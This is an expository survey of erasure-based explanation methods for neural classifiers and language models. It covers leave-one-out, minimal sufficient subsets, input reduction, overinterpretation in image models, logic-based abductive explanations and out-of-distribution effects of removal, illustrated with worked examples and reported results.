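# Erasure-based explanations of neural models: what removing inputs or units shows, and how the approximations differ

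## What erasure asks of a model

An erasure explanation accounts for a neural network's prediction by removing part of the input or part of the network and measuring how the output changes. A word in a sentence mattered if the prediction collapses without it, and perhaps did not matter if the output stays the same. Researchers have applied the idea to text, images and genomic data, and to the internal units of networks. One recurring difficulty is that removing a part can leave the output unchanged even though the network used that part. Another is that an input with a part missing may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the output partly reflects how unusual the input is.

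The network in most of what follows is a text classifier. It takes a piece of text, such as a film review, and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as 0.9 for "positive" and 0.1 for "negative". Its prediction is the label with the highest probability. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up an embedding for each one. An embedding is a list of numbers (fifty in some of the experiments below) that represents the token inside the network. Each layer then computes new lists from the previous ones. Each number in an intermediate list is the output of a hidden unit, and a layer's whole list for one token is the token's hidden state. The last layer turns these numbers into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights, which are the constants in these calculations, until the correct labels receive high probability on a large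 set of examples. Erasure usually starts from the trained network and leaves its weights unchanged.

### One part at a time, or the smallest set that will do

The simplest test removes one part and keeps everything else. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, write it like this. Let $\mathbf{x} = \langle x_1, \dots, x_n \rangle$ be the sentence, $y$ the label that the network predicts for it, and $f(y \mid \mathbf{x})$ the probability of that label. The importance of word $x_i$ is

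$$g(x_i) = f(y \mid \mathbf{x}) - f(y \mid \mathbf{x} \setminus x_i),$$

where $\mathbf{x} \setminus x_i$ is the sentence without that word. Suppose a classifier gives "a superb film" a probability of 0.95 for "positive" and gives "a film" only 0.5. Then "superb" scores 0.45. A word whose removal makes the network more confident scores below zero. This is leave-one-out, and for a sentence of n words it takes n extra runs of the network.

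Researchers now apply the same test to large language models by erasing pieces of the prompt. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) note that computing every value directly takes n model evaluations for a prompt of n tokens, and they look for ways to use fewer. The output is often a generated response instead of a label, so researchers measure the log-probability of that response, though their conventions differ. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) compares the average log-probability per token with and without a given word and keeps only the size of the difference, on the grounds that a change in either direction shows dependence on the word.

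*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) keeps only the positive effects, divides each by their total, and counts a passage as support from the context if its share is at least 1/k, where k is the number of passages. It attributes the rest to knowledge in the model's weights. This rule can fail when two passages state the same fact, because removing either one may change nothing while the other remains. If every score is zero or below, the rule attributes the answer to the model's weights, even though it may well have come from the passages.

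The trouble is general. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, note that leave-one-out can underestimate a part's contribution because of saturation: once there is enough evidence for a label, losing one piece of it hardly moves the output. Subset erasure removes many parts together and looks for the fewest that can stay. For a single input, their objective amounts to

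$$\min_{z \in \{0,1\}^n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad D\big(f(\mathbf{x}) \,\|\, f(\hat{\mathbf{x}})\big) \le m.$$

The mask $z$ has a 1 for every token to keep and a 0 for every token to drop. In the reduced input $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, another vector replaces each dropped embedding, and the choice of that vector matters a good deal. $D$ is a divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and $m$ is the tolerance. The same construction works on hidden states, with a mask over the states of one layer.

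Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, instead look for sufficient input subsets, which are minimal sets of features whose values alone lead to the same decision. *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022) restates the criteria. Each subset must by itself bring the class probability to at least a threshold τ, no smaller subset inside it may do so, and the input left after masking every subset in the collection must give a probability below τ. The subsets in a collection share no features, and one input can have several. A minimal set contains no superfluous features, but a smaller sufficient set may exist elsewhere in the input. A fragment that makes the network far more confident than the full text does passes this threshold but can fail De Cao and colleagues' limit on divergence.

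Leave-one-out tests whether a part is necessary given all the rest, and subset erasure tests whether a set is sufficient without the rest. Suppose a network gives a review 0.95 for "positive" if it contains "superb" or "moving" or both, and 0.5 otherwise. For a review with both words, leave-one-out gives each a score of zero. Subset erasure returns one of the two, and its objective favours neither. Concluding that the network ignored the other word would be a mistake, which De Cao and colleagues call hindsight bias.

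In logic, if x is necessary for y, then y is sufficient for x. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) points out that this does not carry over to causes, which erasure investigates by changing the input and observing the output. Both notions also apply to whole sets. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines a sufficient set as one that preserves the output, and a necessary set as one whose removal leaves the output uninformative. In the invented network, "superb" and "moving" are necessary as a pair, although neither is necessary alone.

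### Two scores for a chosen set

Once somebody has proposed a set of important words, by whatever method, the same two ideas give a way to grade it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each label, call such a set a rationale. For an input $x$, a rationale $r$ and the predicted class $j$, with $m(\cdot)_j$ as the network's probability for that class, they define

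$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j.$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the network's confidence after removing the rationale, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop after removing everything except the rationale, and lower is better, so despite the name, a high score means the rationale is not sufficient. Either score can be negative, which means the network is more confident on the reduced text than on the full text.

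In the invented network, the rationale "superb" has a perfect sufficiency of 0, but its comprehensiveness is also 0, which is as bad as that of a word with no effect. Adding "moving" to the rationale keeps sufficiency at 0 and raises comprehensiveness to 0.45. A search that optimises sufficiency alone may therefore miss "moving".

A rationale can score better on sufficiency just by being longer, so evaluators fix the length in advance. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, write both scores as one expression and vary the share of tokens kept in the input, using 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent for sufficiency and 50, 80, 90 or 95 per cent for comprehensiveness. DeYoung and colleagues rank the tokens by importance and average over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent. On their film reviews, a ranking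 from LIME (a method that fits a simple linear model to the network's responses on altered copies of the input) scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness and 0.093 for sufficiency, against 0.058 and 0.330 for a random ranking. On a reading-comprehension dataset, LIME's sufficiency was −0.079. These scores mean little without the score of a random ranking for comparison, because networks differ in how much removing arbitrary words harms their predictions.

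### Three choices behind every method

Leave-one-out and subset erasure are two of many erasure methods. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) examined 26 published explanation methods in *Explaining by Removing* and found that three choices specify each one.

1. How to remove a part. One can put zeros in its place, blur it, average over values it might have had, or train a network that accepts gaps.
2. Which output to watch. This may be the probability of one label, the network's loss (a penalty that grows as the true label receives less probability), the distance from the original output, or the loss over a whole dataset.
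3. How to summarise the results. An input with d parts has $2^d$ subsets, and no reader wants that many numbers. A summary either gives each part a score or picks out a set.

Covert and colleagues write $u(S)$ for the watched quantity when only the parts in $S$ are present, and $D$ for the set of all parts. Leave-one-out is then $a_i = u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\})$. The reverse, $a_i = u(\{i\}) - u(\{\})$, adds one part to an empty input. The threshold form of subset erasure finds the smallest $S$ with $u(S) \ge t$. Other methods look for a small set whose removal makes $u$ low. The most popular summary among the 26 methods is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, which averages what a part adds to $u$ over every possible order of putting the parts back.

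The third choice affects much more than presentation. The invented network can illustrate this if it also treats "not bad" as positive (0.95) only when both words are present and gives 0.5 otherwise. The table applies five summaries to the same two sets of predictions.

| Summary | "superb", "moving": either is enough | "not", "bad": both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one word | 0 each | 0.45 each |
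| Add one word to an empty input | 0.45 each | 0 each |
| Shapley value | 0.225 each | 0.225 each |
| Smallest sufficient subset | one word, either | both words |
| Smallest set whose removal undoes the prediction | both words | one word, either |

Leave-one-out gives no credit to either word in the redundant pair. The Shapley value gives every word some credit and does not distinguish redundancy from joint dependence. The two set-valued summaries give opposite results in both columns.

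The three choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by recombining them. Existing methods often differ in only one choice. Occlusion, a method from computer vision, removes one region of an image at a time by setting it to zero, and measures the prediction. PredDiff changes only the removal, averaging over plausible values instead of using zeros. CXPlain changes only the output, measuring the loss. RISE changes only the summary, averaging the prediction over random subsets that include the region. So when two methods disagree about a word, the disagreement may come from any of the three choices, and we can't infer much about the network from it until we know which. The amount of computation depends mostly on the summary. Removing each of $d$ parts singly requires evaluating $d$ subsets, while an exact search for the best set may have to examine all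 $2^d$, which is more than a million for twenty tokens.

### Dimensions, units and words

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied leave-one-out at several depths of the same kind of network: to single dimensions of the word embeddings, to hidden units and to whole words. They watched the correct label, where Feng and colleagues watch the predicted one. If $p(e)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label of example $e$, then $S(e) = -\log p(e)$ is the negative log-likelihood, which is close to zero when the network is confident and right. $S_{\neg d}(e)$ is the same quantity after setting dimension $d$ to zero, and the importance of the dimension is the average relative difference over a set of examples $E$:

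$$I(d) = \operatorname*{mean}_{e \in E} \; \frac{S(e) - S_{\neg d}(e)}{S(e)}.$$

If the probability of the correct label falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the negative log-likelihood rises from 0.105 to 0.916, a relative change of about 7.7. The formula as printed subtracts the larger number from the smaller and gives −7.7, but the paper's tables give harmful removals positive scores. Dropping the minus sign in the definition of $S$ would not change the result, because the sign cancels between numerator and denominator. The tables evidently reverse the subtraction. Their scores for removals that improved the prediction support this, since they cluster between −0.6 and −0.93, and the reversed formula cannot give a score below −1.

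So the scale is asymmetric, with benefits capped at −1 and harms unbounded. The score also depends heavily on the network's initial confidence. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.9 scores 9.5, more than the fall from 0.9 to 0.4, though the first is a drop of 0.09 and the second a drop of 0.5.

Li and colleagues trained three networks on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences graded from very negative to very positive. A plain recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word and updates a running state, reached 45.3 per cent accuracy. An LSTM, which adds gates that control what the state retains, reached 50.1 per cent, and a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the sentence in both directions, reached 52.6 per cent. The researchers then scored each word by averaging the effect of erasing it over the test sentences that contain it. "Greatest" scored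 0.7 in the plain network, 5.6 in the LSTM and 9.5 in the bidirectional LSTM, while "disaster" scored 0.02, 3.4 and 3.7. The top word for the bidirectional LSTM was "masterpiece", at 104.

Li and colleagues suggest that gates make a network better at focusing on words that carry sentiment. They may be right, but a network that is only more confident would also get higher scores on this scale, since a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.35 is enough to produce the score of 104. The word rankings within each network are safer evidence than the comparison between networks, and they look sensible, with words such as "dreadful", "pathetic" and "brilliant" near the top.

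The negative scores are perhaps more useful, because they pick out words that mislead the network. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", erasing "bonehead" makes the correct label more likely, giving a score of −0.82. Li and colleagues identify a few patterns in such cases. A sentiment word may describe the film's content rather than its quality ("shame", in a review that praises a film for evoking it). Its context may reverse its meaning, as with "bonehead". It may also appear in a hypothetical or ironic remark, such as "i should be enjoying this", or in a concession, such as a favourable aside in a review that calls the film flat. The bidirectional LSTM's most extreme score, −0.90 for "revelatory", comes from a concession. If the correct label had a probability of 0.1 before the erasure, that score would raise it to about 0.79. This error analysis is possible only because the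 score is computed for the correct label. A score computed for the predicted label shows which words supported the prediction, whether or not it was right.

Removing single words reveals little about phrases, so Li and colleagues looked for the fewest words whose removal changes the sentiment network's label (the last row of the table above). A long review has too many combinations to try them all, so they kept the sentiment network fixed and trained a second network to decide word by word what to delete. They used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that rewards good outcomes. The reward was 1/|D| for changing the label by deleting |D| words, and zero if the label stayed the same. A penalty for switching often between deleting and keeping favoured whole phrases.

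Li and colleagues ran this procedure on TripAdvisor hotel reviews with separate ratings, from 1 to 5, for value, rooms, service and location. When the classifier was a memory network (a model that attends to stored words and sentences), the procedure mostly deleted phrases about the aspect being predicted. With a bidirectional LSTM, it had to delete more words and sometimes removed passages about other aspects. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the memory network is the better model, and it was more accurate on all four aspects, with 39.4 per cent against 29.8 on rooms. However, they show the difference in deletions with only a handful of sample reviews, and a learned deletion policy is not guaranteed to find the smallest set.

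The experiments on embeddings and hidden units used small networks with 50-dimensional embeddings and two hidden layers of 50 units. The networks were trained on tasks such as tagging parts of speech, recognising names, and predicting a word's suffix or frequency. In the part-of-speech network, importance was lower and more even in the higher layers than at the input. Li and colleagues infer that the higher layers spread information over many units, so that removing any one does not change the decision. Leave-one-out alone cannot distinguish this from many units doing nothing, since both produce low scores.

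In the input layer of networks using embeddings from GloVe, a widely used set of ready-made word vectors, a single dimension, the 31st, dominated almost every task. When Li and colleagues removed it and retrained the networks, the 26th dimension became dominant. Importance spread across most of the other dimensions only after both were removed. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 91.2 to 91.4 per cent on part-of-speech tagging and from 95.4 to 95.9 on name recognition. Both dimensions correlate with how common a word is ($R^2$ of 0.55 for the 31st and 0.27 for the 26th), and the only task that got worse was predicting word frequency, where the error rose from 0.349 to 0.413. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random units so that the network cannot rely on just a few, also made the two dimensions less dominant on most tasks, though it lowered accuracy somewhat (to 85.7 per cent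 on part-of-speech tagging).

The 31st dimension's high score was correct for the network that Li and colleagues had trained, because zeroing that dimension damaged the network. But a network retrained without it did as well on nearly every task, since retraining can learn to use the same information from elsewhere in the vector. An erasure score on a finished model therefore measures how much the model depends on a part with its current weights, which can be high even when the task doesn't require that part.

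## Why a small sufficient subset can misdescribe the model

Hindsight bias, as in the example of "superb" and "moving", is inferring that the model didn't use a part of the input because that part can be removed. De Cao and colleagues point out that a part may be removable even though the model's hidden states don't contain the information needed to tell that it is. Often the dispensable parts can be identified only once the answer is available, and the model may have used every part to reach that answer.

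Hindsight bias is a mistake in interpreting a subset. De Cao and colleagues describe its result as over-aggressive pruning, where the explanation leaves out parts that the network used to reach its prediction. This can happen even when the search finds the smallest sufficient subset.

### Counting digits

De Cao and colleagues show the problem on an artificial task that leaves little doubt about what the network has to do. The input is a pair of digits, say 8 and 1, followed by a sequence of up to ten digits. The network must decide whether the sequence contains more 8s than 1s. It first processes each digit in the sequence separately, together with the pair, and a recurrent layer then goes through the results in order. The network is over 99 per cent accurate on test sequences, and it cannot have memorised the answers, because the researchers generated only 10,000 examples out of more than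 ten billion possible sequences.

When De Cao and colleagues plotted the hidden states between the two stages, the states for 8s and 1s separated cleanly from those for all other digits. They conclude that the first stage filters out the irrelevant digits and the recurrent layer counts the rest. A faithful explanation at that point in the network should therefore give equal credit to every 8 and every 1.

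The answer for the sequence 8, 8, 8, 1, 1, 3 is "yes". The table shows what three erasure tests return on this sequence for a network that counts perfectly.

| Test | Digits returned | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest subset that keeps "yes" when the other digits are deleted | any one 8 | One 8 is more than no 1s. |
| Leave-one-out | each of the three 8s | Deleting an 8 leaves two against two. Deleting a 1 or the 3 leaves the 8s ahead. |
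| Smallest subset that guarantees "yes" whatever digits fill the other positions | the three 8s and the 3 | At worst the two free positions hold 1s, and three 8s still win. If the 3 were free too, there could be three 1s. |

All three results are correct. A single 8 is enough to produce the answer, deleting any 8 would change it, and fixing the three 8s and the 3 guarantees it. But none of the tests returns the two 1s, which the network counted, and the last test returns the 3, which the network filtered out before counting.

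The subset omits the 1s because they are evidence against "yes", and the search keeps only digits that support the answer. The network did use the 1s, but the 8s outweighed them. Putting digits back shows their influence. The sequence "8" gives "yes", "8, 1" gives "no", and "8, 8, 1" gives "yes" again, so a subset can stop being sufficient when a digit is restored. Of the 64 possible subsets of the six digits, 32 preserve the answer, and the search reports one of the three smallest.

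De Cao and colleagues found that exact search on the trained network always left a single digit. If a network counted all the 8s and 1s perfectly, its smallest sufficient subset would still be empty when the correct answer is "no", because an empty sequence does not have more 8s than 1s either.

### Deleting words until the prediction changes

Something similar happens with networks trained on real text, and the results look stranger. Feng and colleagues studied it with a procedure they call input reduction:

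1. Record the network's prediction for the full input.
2. Compute the importance of every remaining word.
3. Delete the least important word.
4. Run the network again. If the prediction is the same, return to step 2. If it has changed, restore the last word and stop.

They used three datasets in which each input has two parts, and shortened only one part. In SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, they shortened the question but not the paragraph containing the answer. In VQA, they shortened a question about a picture. In SNLI, where each pair of sentences is labeled "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral" according to how the second relates to the first, they shortened the second sentence.

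In one SQuAD paragraph, two American football teams prepare for a match, the Panthers at the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos at Stanford University. The network gives one probability for the first word of its answer and another for the last.

| Question | Probability of the start | Probability of the end |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 |
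| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The network predicts Stanford University throughout. Once "Broncos" is deleted, a human reader can't tell which team the question is about, but the network's confidence stays at about 0.9 through the first five deletions and falls only at the sixth.

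Leave-one-out would have exposed this fault, because "Broncos" already has the lowest score in the full question. Other faults appear only after several deletions, because the scores change as the sentence shrinks. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" has the highest leave-one-out score at the second step and the lowest at the third. The final fragment can therefore omit a word that matters a great deal in the full sentence.

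Feng and colleagues also ran a version with beam search, which explores several deletions at each step and finds shorter fragments. The final fragments averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the network's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

To test whether people could understand the reduced inputs, the researchers took 200 examples per task that the network had classified correctly and showed the full inputs to one group of crowd workers and the reduced inputs to another. On SQuAD, the workers' F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 80.58 to 31.72. On VQA, accuracy fell from 76.11 to 40.60 per cent. On SNLI, it fell from 76.40 to 27.66 per cent for entailment and from 76.20 to 60.60 for contradiction, but only slightly for neutral pairs, from 55.40 to 52.66.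 The network's accuracy is the same on both versions because the reduction preserves its predictions.

In a second experiment, workers saw the original with two shortened versions, one from input reduction and one with random words deleted to the same length. They preferred the version from input reduction 53.70 per cent of the time on SQuAD, 61.60 on VQA, and between 42.31 and 50.64 on the three SNLI labels. These rates are close to the 50 per cent expected by chance, except perhaps on VQA.

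Feng and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the reduced examples lack the information to support any label. If the workers' answers on SNLI had not depended on the text, their accuracies for the three labels would add up to about 100 per cent, but they add up to 141. The workers still had the whole first sentence and a word or two of the second, which evidently helped, though much less than the full pair, for which the sum is 208.

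### Images with most of the pixels gone

The same thing happens in computer vision. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied the sufficient input subsets method described earlier to CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs in ten classes. They ranked the pixels of each photograph by deleting them one after another, kept the last 5 per cent (about 51 of 1,024), and set the rest to zero, which is the average pixel value after normalisation.

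Three kinds of network, all trained on full images, classified these remnants almost as accurately as the originals. A ResNet18, for example, scored 94.76 per cent on the remnants and 95.17 per cent on the full images. Average confidence in the predicted class was higher on the remnants, by 0.012 to 0.035 depending on the network. With a random 5 per cent of pixels, accuracy was about 10 per cent, which is chance. Four people who classified the remnants of 100 images averaged 19.2 per cent accuracy, compared with roughly 94 per cent for people on full images.

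Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when regions that mean nothing to people give a network strong evidence for a class. On ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, a sufficient subset for "pizza" was mostly the plate's outline and the table behind it, and the subsets for "traffic light" and "street sign" included pixels of sky.

Where these pixels lie can depend on the search method as well as the network. For one of the CIFAR-10 networks, the subsets clustered along the bottom edge of the image, and Carter and colleagues traced this to the way their search broke ties. When many pixels are equally dispensable, the search has to drop some of them first, and the tie-breaking rule partly determines which ones remain. A different search on the same dataset produced subsets with many pixels around the edges. Both sets of results are sufficient, so neither is wrong, but a person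 looking at just one could easily attribute a pattern to the network when the search method produced it.

### Logic or overconfidence

These examples have two different causes, and improving the network would remove only one of them.

The counting network correctly answers "yes" for the sequence "8". The single digit still misdescribes the computation because sufficiency compares only the outputs for the full and reduced inputs. These outputs can agree even when the network computed them from different evidence.

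The fragment "did", by contrast, has no correct answer, so a probability of 0.91 is a mistake. Feng and colleagues attribute such cases mainly to overconfidence. Training rewards a network for giving high probability to the correct label on ordinary examples, but does not reward it for low confidence on inputs that fit no label. Because training for too long is known to inflate confidence, they also tested networks saved earlier in training, and these produced similar fragments. In the "Broncos" example, a network with sensible confidence would have divided its probability between Stanford and San Jose State once the team's name was removed.

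De Cao and colleagues used the same question and paragraph with a later network, BERT, and let exact search remove words from both. The search discarded the question and kept little except "Stanford University", mostly because choosing the answer is reasonable when it is the only text left, whatever the question was. It would be absurd to conclude that BERT ignores questions, because a network that did would give the same answer to every question about a paragraph.

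In *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) shortened only the questions, as Feng and colleagues had done, because changing the paragraph can make the answer impossible or trivial. They tested whether newer networks, pretrained on large amounts of text, would produce more sensible fragments. BERT and XLNet were thought to be better calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities matched their accuracy more closely, including on unfamiliar data. But their SQuAD fragments averaged only 2.32 and 2.65 tokens, down from 11.54 in the full questions. For 40 per cent of the questions, the fragment was empty. BERT was more confident on the fragment than on the full question in 85 per cent of cases.

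Longpre and colleagues take this as evidence that poor calibration is not the cause. It is evidence against the idea that improving calibration in general would fix the problem. But good calibration on ordinary questions, or on questions from another dataset, does not imply good calibration on fragments, which are the inputs that matter here. A network that becomes more confident as more of the question is removed is overconfident on those fragments. On this point their measurements seem to support Feng and colleagues' description, though the cause of the overconfidence remains an open question.

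Feng and colleagues reduced the overconfidence by fine-tuning their networks to give uncertain predictions on fragments, which made the fragments longer and somewhat easier for people to use. But such training would help with the counting example only if it made the network give a wrong answer for a sequence consisting of one 8.

### What a sufficient subset does establish

A defender of erasure can reply that calling a subset sufficient is a claim about inputs and outputs, and that the claim is true. A single 8 is enough to produce "yes", and "did" alone gets the same answer as the full question. On this view, people are wrong to treat the subset as a record of the computation.

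I think this reply is correct, but accepting it means giving up what many people want to use an explanation for. Suppose a bank wants to know whether its model used an applicant's age when it refused a loan. The applicant's income and debts may be sufficient for the refusal even if the model counted age in the applicant's favour. Age would then be missing from the subset because it counted against refusal, like the 1s in the counting example. Its absence from a sufficient subset is therefore poor evidence that the model did not use it.

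Carter and colleagues are more positive about small sufficient subsets, arguing that if a network depends on meaningless pixels, a faithful method should return them. A method that favours sensible-looking regions would hide the problem. They mention a classifier that detected skin cancer partly from the rulers in photographs, which were there because a dermatologist was already suspicious. A small sufficient subset containing only the ruler would be a useful warning.

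Carter and colleagues trained new networks on their 5 per cent subsets alone to show that the subsets contain real patterns in the data. These networks reached 92.5 to 95.0 per cent accuracy on the corresponding subsets of test images, whereas networks trained and tested on random 5 per cent subsets reached only 50 to 54 per cent. Subsets selected with one kind of network also worked for training another kind. They conclude that the dataset itself contains shortcuts sufficient for high accuracy.

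This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the original network's prediction guided the choice of pixels in both the training and test images. The pattern of surviving pixels may itself reveal that prediction, and a new network could learn to read it. Without retraining, one ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8 per cent accuracy, but another that differed only in its random start managed only 25.8 per cent on the same subsets. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that there are many different patterns for a network to learn, but we would also expect this result if the search had found quirks of one network.

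The evidence on this point is better for text. Feng and colleagues gave 150 SNLI fragments to a network with a different architecture, and it made the same prediction as the original network 81.3 per cent of the time. Longpre and colleagues found that two copies of a question-answering network, trained from different random starts, produced fragments with 57.1 per cent overlap, compared with 13.8 per cent for random deletions. Fragments produced by a network trained on one dataset also helped networks trained on another, closing on average 46.6 per cent of the performance gap between randomly shortened questions and full ones.

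Longpre and colleagues infer that the fragments contain useful signals that people can't interpret, and that these signals don't come only from one dataset's biases. When they trained networks to be uncertain on fragments, F1 on twelve other datasets fell by 2.7 points on average, though the effect varied widely and was often within the margin of error. But the answers in all their datasets are stretches of text from a passage, so the datasets may share biases, such as a tendency for questions to be about the most prominent name in the passage. Successful transfer is therefore stronger evidence against an accident of one network than against a shortcut.

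Sufficiency alone doesn't show whether a fragment is a shortcut. If a network relies on rulers, a ruler would push other images towards "cancer" too. An ordinary sufficient subset doesn't show that it would have the same effect in other inputs, because it has been tested with only one replacement for everything else. For example, a single 8 produces "yes" on its own but "no" when a 1 is also present.

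### Subsets with a guarantee

A separate line of research removes this weakness by requiring the prediction to survive every possible replacement. Its central notion has several names, including sufficient reason, prime-implicant explanation and abductive explanation, which *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) treats as equivalent. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, define it as follows. Let $\mathbf{v}$ be the actual input, $\kappa$ the classifier, $c = \kappa(\mathbf{v})$ its prediction and $\mathbb{F}$ the set of all possible inputs. An abductive explanation is a set of features $X$ such that

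$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}: \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c,$$

and no smaller set inside $X$ has this property. In words, every input that agrees with the original on the features in $X$ gets the same prediction. This is the last test in the counting table, and the single 8 fails it, because an 8 followed by five 1s gives "no". Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, makes this objection to informal explanations in general: the same explanation can be consistent with opposite predictions, such as a bank approving a loan and refusing it.

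The stricter definition also simplifies the search, because fixing more features can never break the guarantee. An algorithm can start with all the features fixed, try to free each one in turn, and leave it free if the guarantee still holds. A single pass produces a minimal set, meaning that no remaining feature can be freed without breaking the guarantee, though a smaller set may exist. This procedure resembles input reduction, except that each step requires a proof about all possible replacements instead of one run of the network.

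Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, measured how often informal methods meet a milder form of this standard, in which the dropped pixels may vary only within a bounded distance of their original values. Over 100 images per dataset, the sufficient input subsets met it in 22 per cent of cases on handwritten digits, 0 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 6 per cent on traffic signs. Anchors, which tests its subsets on random samples, met it in 25, 3 and 17 per cent. These failures are not errors in the methods, because neither guarantees more than it tests. But they show that success with one replacement, or with a sample of them, implies little about the rest.

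The guarantee takes a long time to compute. Bassan and colleagues sped up the proofs by working first on a simplified network, but still needed an average of about 2 minutes for a digit, 20 minutes for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly 3 hours for a traffic sign. The sets are also large, averaging 204 of the 784 pixels in a digit with a time limit of 100 seconds. Progress since then has been limited. *FAME* (2026) reports results for a residual network on CIFAR-10 but describes exact methods as intractable for complex models, while *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) leaves convolutional networks, the standard design for images, to future work.

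Part of the difficulty is that the definition covers replacements that would never occur. Marques-Silva describes two remedies, which are to consider only inputs that can arise and to accept a high probability in place of certainty. In the counting example, a subset chosen to make the answer probable would be no more likely to include the 1s than one chosen to make it certain. De Cao and colleagues generated their sequences so that each position had a one-in-four chance of holding an 8 and the same chance of holding a 1. A random sequence of six such digits has a 39 per cent chance of giving "yes". Fixing one 8 raises this to 62 per cent, fixing two to 86, and fixing three to 98. Adding the two 1s to the three 8s lowers it to 75 per cent.

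Huang and colleagues call a feature necessary if it belongs to every abductive explanation of a prediction, relevant if it belongs to at least one, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. The prediction for 8, 8, 8, 1, 1, 3 has only one abductive explanation, which contains the 8s and the 3, so those are necessary and the 1s are irrelevant. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues, by Occam's razor, that an explanation has no reason to include an irrelevant feature. That is sensible if the aim is to find what guarantees the answer, but the 1s were as relevant to the network's calculation, in the ordinary sense of the word, as the 8s.

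This happens because formal explanations depend only on the function that a network computes, as *On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs* (2022) says. Suppose a second network, built for sequences of six digits, counts the 8s and the digits that are neither 8 nor 1, but never counts the 1s. It answers "yes" if twice the first count plus the second is more than six. For our sequence this gives 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, so the answer is "yes", and simple algebra shows that the two networks agree on every six-digit sequence. They therefore have the same abductive explanations. The three 8s and the 3 are exactly the digits that the second network counts, but they describe the first network poorly. Telling the two apart requires evidence from inside the networks, such as the hidden states that De Cao and colleagues plotted.

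## How removal distorts the input, and what each replacement does

A text classifier needs an embedding for every token, so it cannot leave a position empty. To run the network on a review without the word "superb", a researcher has to put something else in its place or move the later words up to close the gap. Either way, the network receives a complete input that differs from the original. Removal therefore always means replacement, and a word's importance depends on the replacement value as well as on the word. Hase and colleagues make the same point about all scores of this kind, which always compare the original with some altered input, even when nobody mentions it.

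The altered input is usually out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the network's training data. For example, few film reviews consist of two unconnected words, and few photographs contain black squares.

### What a fall in confidence means

Suppose a classifier's confidence in "positive" falls from 0.95 to 0.6 when a researcher replaces "superb" with a special token. The network may have lost evidence that the word carried. The token may also have disrupted the computation, as it might have if it had replaced any other word. Hooker and colleagues described this confound in 2019, noting that with out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, it is hard to tell whether a model does worse because information is missing or because the input is unfamiliar.

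Hase and colleagues object that for one trained network, replacing the word clearly caused the fall, because the researcher changed nothing else. The network might have responded differently if its training data had included such inputs, but then it would have been a different network. They conclude that the case against OOD inputs needs a stronger argument, and they base theirs on what people expect to learn from an explanation.

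They borrow a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, who call an explanation socially misaligned when people expect one kind of information from it and get another. Someone told that a word was important to a prediction expects to find out how the network learned to use that word as evidence, so the training data and the training algorithm should determine the answer. But the network had no data to learn from on OOD inputs. Its output there depends much more on its random initial weights, the random order of its training examples, and its prior, meaning the assumptions its designer built in. The explanation then reflects factors that someone asking why a review was classified as "positive" did not want to know about.

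Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained on a sentiment dictionary to classify the sentiment of single words. They remove a word by replacing it with the mask token, a special symbol that stands for a hidden word. Since each input is only one word long, removal always leaves only the mask token. Every importance score therefore depends on the network's output for the mask token, although the dictionary has no entry for it and training never set that output.

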